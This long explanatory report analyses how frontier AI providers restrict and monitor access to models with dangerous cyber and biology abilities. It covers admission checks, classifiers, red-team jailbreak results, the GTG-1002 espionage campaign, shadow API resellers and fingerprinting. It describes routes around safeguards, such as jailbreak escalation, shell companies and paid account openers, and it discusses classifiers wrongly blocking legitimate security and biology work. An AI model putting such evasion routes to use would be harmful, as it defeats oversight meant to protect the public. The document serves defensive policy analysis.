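Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access to a restricted model and 50 of them are malicious. The provider's check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones. It therefore rejects 45 malicious applicants and admits 5, and it also rejects about 498 of the 9,950 legitimate applicants.

Only about 8% of rejected applicants are malicious, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone is an attacker. This is a good reason to allow appeals or new applications, but these also give attackers another try. The table shows the results if everyone who was rejected applies once more and the check is just as accurate the second time. It also shows the results of a stricter check, which catches 98% of malicious applicants but rejects 15% of legitimate ones.

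| Policy | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original check, one application each | 5 | About 498 |
| Original check, one further try | 9 or 10 | About 25 |
| Stricter check, one application each | 1 | About 1,493 |

The second row treats each try as independent, which is too simple. A provider can compare a new application with the old one and so catch more attackers than the table shows. A legitimate applicant who was rejected for a blurry photo will probably get in next time, but a small firm without the right certificate will fail again.

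The stricter check keeps out four more attackers and turns away nearly 1,000 more legitimate users. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what one attacker could do with the model and what the rejected defenders would have fixed. The stricter check is easy to justify if a single attacker could use the model to shut down a power grid. It would probably do more harm than good if the model mainly speeds up routine malware analysis. A provider can also use a light check for the lower tier and a strict one for the higher tier.

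### How the wrong people get in

An attacker who would fail the check can use the API key of someone who passed. Some keys end up behind shadow APIs, which are unlicensed services that resell access. Anthropic therefore requires keys in its lowest tier to expire within seven days. In the higher tiers, customers who use its developer console must turn keys off. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

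Hardware keys help prevent account theft because a thief cannot copy the secret stored on the device. They don't stop an approved user from deliberately sharing access by signing in and running a stranger's requests.

Employees and contractors of admitted firms are harder to control. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, and an administrator can then add colleagues without a new application. In the two higher tiers, only people on the team named in the application may join. The organisation has to attest that it runs background checks, so Anthropic partly relies on its word. If a company uses an outside testing firm, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for itself. A company could get around this by giving a contractor a staff account, and Anthropic might not notice.

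A cheaper subscription can also give too many people access. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval applies to every user in the organisation, so sales staff get the same loosened safeguards as security staff. Enterprise customers can limit access to particular roles.

An ownership check establishes only who owned the customer on the day it applied. If a company from a barred country buys an approved firm six months later, the same employees may keep using the same accounts. A provider can require customers to report a sale and can search company registers again at intervals. Without a later check, the ownership rule is much weaker for existing customers than for new ones.

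### Who gets left out

In June, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Choosing organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people makes sense when places are scarce, but it favours large organisations. Those without access can use the ordinary models, though Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

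The later programmes admit small defenders mainly to the lower tiers. A consultant who works alone cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Anthropic also asks small firms without accreditation for two certified testers. Daybreak Red is closed to individual applicants too. The disadvantage grew as OpenAI released new models. In November, Blue customers still had only standard safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models, so individuals who wanted fewer refusals had to use an older model. OpenAI said it was working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue customers.

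These rules fit open-source maintainers poorly, because a volunteer may have no company, security certificate or budget and still look after code that runs on millions of machines. For some maintainers, the public record of their work is better evidence than a business registration. Anthropic let maintainers seek access to Mythos Preview through a separate open-source programme and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. More than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

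In September, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers, and aimed for them to use it within six months. The money removes the cost of the model, but a small utility also needs someone with time to check the flaws the model finds and install the repairs. OpenAI therefore included training and technical help, starting with a pilot for public-sector and water-system defenders.

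## Limiting and monitoring what admitted users do

Admission checks do little to protect a model on general sale, because almost anyone can open an account. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, run on the same weights. Safeguards that work after sign-in stop ordinary Fable customers from using Mythos's hacking skills. Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests, runs classifiers on the traffic, passes blocked requests to a weaker model, and stores what customers send to search for patterns. Each of these layers sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the combination defence in depth and says it makes the model very difficult to misuse.

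### Classifiers and the fallback model

Refusal training relies on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Classifiers are separate systems that the attacker must also get past. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally. It sends anything suspicious to a second AI model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out step by step, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

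The classifiers can't block everything to do with hacking, because defenders do much of the same work. After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories it uses.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block for now |
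| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic blocks requests in the high-risk category for all Fable users because legitimate and harmful ones can read the same. It also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" is much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic reasons that a minor jailbreak will then unlock only requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it.

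When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 and a notice that the model has changed. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. By November, most apps sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A wrong block disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would, so Anthropic can use stricter classifiers.

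But the fallback limits only the danger the new model adds. A harmful request still reaches a capable model with weaker safeguards.

One of Fable's safeguards was originally invisible. For some requests about building frontier AI models, Anthropic planned to alter the query or steer the answer without telling the user, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card. After a strong backlash, the company switched to the visible fallback within 48 hours. An invisible safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but legitimate customers who get a worse answer won't know to complain.

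### Testing before launch

Before the release, Anthropic had its own staff and outsiders attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable.

Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long task reliably. They were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released Fable. The institute described these results as interim and warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by the time taken.

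Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. About 100,000 attempts in the public contest produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal one, which would work across a wide range of forbidden requests. However, these contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, not Fable. A private contest on Fable received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants also had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after being blocked.

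Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back and try again after a block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Anthropic doubts that the 5% is a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had defensive uses. But an outside company, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite safeguards very similar to Fable's. The company needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version. Fable's safeguards make jailbreaking harder, but a skilled team may still succeed given a week.

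### The classifier added in June

Three days after the launch, a US order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block this behaviour and says the classifier stops the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

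The 99% figure is Anthropic's own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That general endorsement doesn't confirm the figure. Anthropic also doesn't say in its announcement how many attempts the figure is based on.

The figure covers only one known technique, not all harmful requests to Fable, and a different technique might work much more often. Anthropic says that in the small share of cases that aren't blocked, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

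The original bypass may not have been very dangerous either. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the new classifier did little to reduce the risk of attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

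### Wrongly blocked work

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Checking all 10,098 flags by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours. A second classifier that checks only the flagged requests can reduce this work. If it confirms 99% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the rest, the provider blocks 98 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but both may well misclassify the same ambiguous request.

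At Fable's launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the block was correct, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The same practitioner said that, in testing, legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than that. Both claims can be true because Anthropic's average includes many customers who never ask about security.

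The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the broad safeguards by arguing that customers would otherwise have had no Fable at all, and that getting Opus only 5% of the time is better than always getting it. This is a good argument for most programmers, but it doesn't help a virologist much.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Fable could then answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

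Blocks on cybersecurity requests also fell. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives in September. Some of this improvement came from a looser policy rather than a classifier that was better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic had begun to let Fable look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them.

### Repeated attempts, rate limits and bans

An attacker who fails once can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the provider bans the attacker after five attempts, that chance falls to about 5%.

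If a rate limit allows the account only ten attempts a day, the attacker needs ten days to make 100, which gives the provider longer to notice but doesn't change the 63%.

The 5% figure assumes that the attacker can't return after a ban. Someone with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts again, so bans depend on identity checks. Attempts also aren't really independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and the UK AISI testers got further with more time.

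The provider also can't automatically ban everyone who triggers a classifier five times. With the 1% error rate from the earlier example, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 97% chance of being wrongly flagged at least five times. Before banning anyone, the provider has to keep the flagged requests and check whether they form a pattern, such as repeated attempts at the same forbidden task.

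### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Before Fable 5, some business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic then required 30 days' retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability, on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that the requirement overrode the existing agreements and that customers couldn't opt out.

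Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, the systems flag it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they open one. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged interactions for up to two years. If most flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, much of this material will come from innocent customers.

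Many customers in regulated industries found the rule difficult because laws and contracts limit who may see their data. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems monitor it for serious misuse and stolen credentials. The systems send flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

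This works well if a thief has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank will want to stop the thief. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, or if the employee who receives the alert is misusing the model. Anthropic's live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply in those cases, but its staff may not see the evidence that connects suspicious requests.

In November, 30-day retention was still the default, including for the new Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications while Anthropic introduces the new system. Until these customers switch to that system, Anthropic can block their individual requests but can't search a month of their traffic for a pattern.

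### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Monitoring exposed a serious case of misuse in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September and, after investigating, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group manipulated Claude into helping it spy on about 30 targets, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, automated 80–90% of the work of breaking in, from scouting targets to preparing data for theft.

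Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but only after the attackers had breached a small number of organisations (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*). The safeguards had let through enough requests for the attackers to succeed, and Anthropic found the campaign in the records too late to protect those victims. Such a delay matters more when a model does most of the work, because the attackers can get more done before anyone notices.

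The published account comes mainly from Anthropic, and it can't show how many similar campaigns went undetected. Anthropic has found more groups since then. Malpedia's entry for the same report (2025) also lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, with 37 group labels. The increase could mean misuse has grown, Anthropic has become better at finding it, or both.

### Whether any bypass is acceptable

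Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that narrow jailbreaks are unavoidable because no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company therefore tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and relies on monitoring to catch the ones that work. It warns that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, new model releases would essentially stop across the industry.

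The opposing view is that a dangerous model shouldn't be on sale if anyone can get past its safeguards. The US government did not publicly state such a rule, but its order against Fable 5 came close to applying one. There are good arguments for the rule. A bad enough safeguard failure would give the public the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. A narrow jailbreak can also lead to a broader one, as the UK AISI testers showed when they extended theirs from single questions to several steps of an attack. And the company selling the model also decides whether a jailbreak is minor.

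Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which could make that decision less arbitrary. Scores run from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however widely it works. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would score at or near 0. Withdrawing a model over such a jailbreak would deprive customers of a useful product and do little to hinder attackers. However, the score depends on which existing tools are used for comparison, and a developer could choose ones that make jailbreaks of its own models look harmless.

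The better policy depends on how much harm one success can do before the provider reacts. Breaking into a company's network usually takes many steps, so monitoring has a chance to stop the attack partway, although it was too slow for some of GTG-1002's targets. In biology, a single answer might contain what an attacker needs, and the attacker would still have it after the account was banned. Layered defence is therefore reasonable for most cyber misuse, but a much stricter standard makes sense where one answer could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's choices are roughly in line with this. By September it let Fable look for software flaws but kept the model's most advanced biology abilities behind separate access programmes.

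## Selling through intermediaries and detecting unlicensed resale

Monitoring works best when a developer deals with its customers directly, but many customers reach a model through another company. A bank might buy Claude from the cloud platform that runs its other software, and its sales staff might use Claude inside a customer database without knowing which model they are using. The developer licenses these arrangements and can write its restrictions into the contract. It has no such control over unlicensed resellers, who sell access to people in countries the developer refuses to serve.

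### Cloud platforms and other companies' products

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models alongside storage and computing power. The platform normally holds the customer's identity records, and its contract with the developer determines what the developer can see. These contracts are usually confidential.

A software company can also build a model into its own product. Salesforce, for example, made Claude the default model in its sales software and in Slack, its messaging service, according to the investor Tunguz. The users are Salesforce's customers, and unless Salesforce passes on some identifier, Anthropic may see thousands of them as a single account with heavy use.

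The table shows the usual position on each route. A contract can change it, for instance by requiring the platform to share customers' names.

| Route | Who knows the customer | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud platform | Platform | Platform, and the developer if the contract allows it | Platform, for one customer; developer, by withdrawing the model |
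| Another company's product | Product company | Product company, and whoever runs the model for it | Product company, for one user; developer, for the whole product |
| Host of an open-weight model | Host | Host | Host; the developer can only enforce its licence |

A developer that sells directly can ban a single customer. If it sells through an intermediary and can't identify the customer, it has to either ask the intermediary to act or stop serving all of the intermediary's users. When OpenAI gave notice that it would end access for Cursor, a coding tool, the decision affected all of Cursor's users.

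### What the contract has to pass on

Restrictions affect an intermediary's customers only if someone applies them to those customers. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, covered every platform that offered Claude Fable 5. Country and ownership rules also need to cover every platform, because the platform has the customer's registration documents and the developer may not.

The contract also has to set how quickly the platform must act on a warning. If the developer's systems flag a series of requests from a cloud platform as a possible attack, the developer can't tell which customer sent them. The platform can, but it has no reason to look until the developer warns it. Someone at the platform must therefore be responsible for receiving the warning, matching it to an account and responding.

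Some terms limit what customers may pass on to their own clients. Anthropic, for example, allows approved security firms to pass on only finished work. Without such a term, an approved firm could give unapproved users access to the model.

Even a well-written contract depends on how carefully the platform checks its customers. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which summarises a South Korean newspaper report, describes resellers setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that then sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. This second-hand account doesn't estimate how many succeed, but the method is plausible because a new company with local directors could pass any ownership check that stops at the registered owner.

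### Licence terms for hosts of open-weight models

A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it often has no relationship with the developer beyond the licence that comes with the weights.

The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, tried to use its licence to control large hosts. It had released earlier versions of GLM under the permissive MIT licence, but it published GLM-5.3 in late August 2026 with a new clause, quoted in the newsletter Interconnects AI. The clause applies to a company with a "Model as a Service" business if the company and its affiliates have had revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. The company must pass Z.ai's security review before it uses the model commercially, and Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason.

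According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence defines a model-as-a-service business as one that lets third parties run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into specific features, and services that only relay requests to models hosted by others. A company that used GLM-5.3 only to summarise sales calls in its own software would therefore not need a review, whatever its revenue. The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so a large cloud platform that sold access to the model would need a review even if it earned almost nothing from GLM-5.3.

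The clause is a weak safeguard against misuse. The largest cloud companies probably have better security than most hosts, yet a small host with no security staff needs no review. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists the licence as "other" and does not restrict downloads, so an attacker can get the model without requesting access. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, which does not contain the clause.

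The review may also have a commercial purpose, because it gives Z.ai leverage over the companies best able to profit from hosting its model. Tunguz compares such terms to software that is free until the customer grows large enough to pay. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is more explicit about the commercial purpose. Interconnects AI reports that its M3 licence requires companies above a revenue threshold to reach an agreement with MiniMax and also prohibits some uses.

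Hosts of the same open-weight model can also monitor its use differently. Opper's *GLM-5.3*, a vendor's comparison of hosts, says that the American company Arcee keeps prompts for an unstated period, only to look for abuse. It says that Baidu's platform in China logs content, but not why. A customer who wants to avoid monitoring can choose between hosts or run the model privately.

### Why people buy from shadow APIs

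*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a shadow API as a service that gives indirect access to a proprietary model, gets around the official provider's country limits, and sells access on its own credentials or credits without documenting where that access comes from. Not every unofficial seller meets all three conditions. The definition excludes both Microsoft, which sells OpenAI models, and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models and discloses the route. The table shows the main differences.

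| | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | Public | Undisclosed |
| Seller | A company that buyers can verify | Typically an individual |
| Countries | Only those the provider allows | Includes restricted countries |
| Payment | Company invoices | Often a personal Alipay or WeChat account |
| Legal documents | Terms of service and a privacy policy | Often none |

Country limits create much of the demand for resellers. OpenAI doesn't offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran, for example. Payment is another barrier. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, explains that signing up with Anthropic requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. A reseller handles all this, along with any identity check, and takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

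Many buyers also want a lower price, but that can't explain the whole market. One service that Zhang and colleagues tested charged 9% more than the official price for OpenAI and Google models, so its customers were presumably paying for access or convenience. Another charged about 30% less than the official price for those models, but five times the official price for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models Chinese customers can buy directly.

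For Claude, the discounts can be enormous. Qian puts typical prices at 70–90% below Anthropic's. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a post on a security vendor's blog, tracked 49 resellers and found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $64. That is about 2 cents for each dollar of credit. (The post itself gives the rate as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, apparently because it confused yuan with dollars.)

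Resellers can sell access cheaply by splitting a subscription with a large monthly allowance among dozens of customers, or by registering accounts in bulk to collect promotional credits and student discounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens*. Participants in an online discussion also accused some resellers of paying with stolen card details, but offered no evidence of how common this was. A reseller can also cut its costs by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

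### How Zhang and colleagues audited the market

Zhang and colleagues began the audit with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which called at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that called the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services.

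The study identified 17 shadow APIs, which appeared in the code of 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. By December 2025, the work associated with the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations. Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three popular services, which they called A, E and H. This made 24 endpoints, each being one model sold by one service. Between September and December 2025, they sent identical questions to the endpoints and to the official APIs, and averaged the results over three runs.

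Service E came close to the official APIs on mathematics and science questions, scoring an average of 2.64 percentage points lower. The average shortfall was 6.46 points for Service H and 9.81 for Service A. Some models had much larger shortfalls. Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower through Service A than through Google on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

The largest drop came on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through all three shadow APIs. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs than through Google's. GPT-5-mini stayed close to its official scores on both tests. A hospital that tested a shadow API with GPT-5-mini might wrongly conclude that the service's other models were reliable too.

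Zhang and colleagues also found differences in safety when they tried to jailbreak the models and scored the answers for harmfulness. With one technique, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a researcher who used a shadow API would have thought Google's model was safer than it was. GPT-5-mini's score doubled in one test, but only from 0.02 to 0.04.

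### How model fingerprinting works

A low score shows that a service isn't reproducing the official model's behaviour, but not which model is answering. Zhang and colleagues investigated that with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that uses differences in how models tend to phrase their answers.

1. The tester sends a fixed set of questions to many known models. Software converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map.
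2. The tester sends the same questions to the endpoint under investigation and converts its answers in the same way.
3. The software measures the distance from the endpoint to each known model and picks the nearest.

Zhang and colleagues compared the endpoints with 60 known models. An endpoint failed if the nearest model wasn't the one the service claimed to sell. They also flagged endpoints that matched the claimed model but had a distance more than 1.25 times the official API's. For GPT-5-mini, the official API's distance was 14.57, so the limit was about 18.21. Service E passed at 16.01, while service A exceeded the limit at 18.63.

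Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, failed. Another three matched the right model but exceeded the distance limit.

To check the method, the team built six test endpoints, three of which secretly used a different model. LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. If the 3% rate held for the shadow APIs, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the check included only three kinds of substitution, and a real reseller may do something the testers didn't anticipate.

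The team also tested statistically whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model, without identifying the model. The test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between shadow and official APIs, which supports the general finding that many endpoints don't behave like the official ones. But it missed about 19% of the substitutions in the controlled check, so passing it is fairly weak evidence that a service uses the model it advertises.

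### What the failed fingerprints mean

The table sorts the 11 failures (45.83% of the endpoints) by what the fingerprint matched. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the endpoint gave buyers an inferior model.

| Apparent substitution | Endpoints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A small model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B; GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B |
| The same developer's model without extended reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat |
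| An older version | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat matched a version from March 2025 |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5; Gemini-2.0-flash matched Gemini-2.5-flash |

The last group is odd because a dishonest reseller would normally substitute a cheaper model. Service E sold Gemini-2.0-flash for $0.29 per million output tokens, while Google charged $2.50 for the newer model that the fingerprint matched. E may have had much cheaper access, or LLMmap may have misidentified the model because the two are similar.

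The GPT-5 matches are hard to believe for a different reason. On services A and E, the fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet GPT-5's scores on AIME 2025 fell by only 2.22 to 7.78 points on these services, and a model that small is unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics. The services may have sent different requests to different models. LLMmap also always returns the nearest of its 60 reference models, even when the true model isn't among them.

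Other matches fit the performance results better. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its endpoint matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it nearly equalled GPT-4o-mini on science questions but scored only 3.33% on the AIME 2025 math problems, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 14.44%. A buyer who tried only the science questions could easily have missed the switch.

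Fingerprinting can also miss the problems that matter most to a buyer. The endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched the real model's fingerprint on all three services, including the endpoints that did badly on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. That is probably not the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored about 73% on the same test through its official API. Cutting answers short or a fault at a supplier shared by all three services could also produce very low scores.

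Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches another. They don't claim to know the cause, and they say a mismatch doesn't establish that the operator meant to deceive anyone. A reseller may itself have bought access from a dishonest supplier. Service E drew on more than 54 suppliers, some with undisclosed sources, although the team chose only endpoints that E labelled as official.

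The results apply only to the 24 endpoints during those months, not to the other 14 services, and a reseller can change its supplier overnight. The audit included no Claude models, so it can't show how often the discounted Claude access on sale in 2026 was genuine.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between price and the drop in accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful, but 24 endpoints are too few to support that conclusion. Still, a buyer can't rely on price alone, because service A charged the full official price for its doubtful GPT-5.

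### Defeated country rules and doubtful models

Resale undermines country restrictions because a user in a blocked country needs only an account with the reseller. Some of these users may be getting a different model from the one advertised, so counting customers of shadow APIs overstates how many people in restricted countries use the real models.

Reseller fraud is most likely to affect casual buyers, and a well-resourced group that wants the real model for an attack can probably still find it. More than half of the endpoints matched the advertised model, and Gemini-2.5-pro matched on all three services. A skilled buyer can also test several resellers and keep the one that works. Websites already check for substitution, and some resellers advertise that their models have passed verification, although buyers can't necessarily trust the claim.

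Shadow APIs can damage research long after the purchase. If a paper reports results for GPT-5 but its code called a shadow API, readers can't tell which model produced them. Zhang and colleagues recommend using official access where possible. Researchers who can't should fingerprint the endpoint, compare its answers with official ones, and run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions. They should also repeat some checks during the study and publish the endpoint's address.

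The team also suggests that developers provide a simple way to verify a model's identity. This would help honest customers of cloud platforms and other intermediaries, but it could also help people in blocked countries choose a reliable reseller. A developer could limit this by offering verification only through licensed intermediaries.

### How large the market is

Nobody has published a reliable count of resellers or their customers. The 17 services in the audit are only those that researchers left visible in public code. Lenhard's count of 49 includes only resellers whose prices he tracked. DT Next repeats a report of tens of thousands of resellers in China but doesn't explain how they were counted.

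Local reports suggest that the trade is common and fairly open. One occupant of a Beijing office building said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Qian describes resellers advertising on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Chinese rules would require them to register their AI services and pass a security assessment, but she says most avoid punishment. The risk grows with the size of the business.

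The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of users. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one network used for copying its models ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. A reseller might put dozens of ordinary customers on one account, or keep hundreds of spare accounts to replace any that Anthropic bans.

### Pooled accounts and paid identity checks

A Claude reseller, which Chinese developers call a transfer station, usually runs a server outside China. The customer's software sends requests to this server, which forwards them through one of the reseller's accounts and returns the answers. Qian describes separate businesses that supply the accounts, phone numbers and payment cards. If Anthropic shuts down one reseller, these suppliers remain in business and the customers can move to another.

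Pooling also makes it harder to detect misuse by looking for suspicious patterns in a single account, because one account may contain requests from dozens of people and one attacker's requests may be spread over many accounts. The reseller can also read everything that passes through its server. Qian says logs of this traffic may have become a commodity for training models and for fraud, but IBTimes UK notes that in her research she treats their systematic collection and sale as unconfirmed.

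Identity checks have not stopped the supply of accounts. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* reports that Chinese brokers recruited people to open accounts in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude. One woman opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and payment card that the brokers gave her. She earned about $1 and never learned who would use the account. A student who recruited about 20 people said some were asked to complete a face check, and the job ended if they failed.

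In these cases, the document and the face can both be genuine, so better forgery detection wouldn't help. If Anthropic later traces an attack to the account, it may find only someone who was paid a dollar to register it. Some brokers already had a network of recruits from arranging the same kind of identity check for cryptocurrency exchanges.

The checks raise costs, but resellers can spread them across customers. One online shop that Cheng examined charged $20 for identity verification on top of a monthly fee. If a reseller shares a verified account among 20 customers, the check adds only $1 per customer. If Anthropic bans the account every week, the reseller needs about four checks a month, which adds about $4 per customer, plus the cost of the lost subscriptions.

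### What enforcement has achieved

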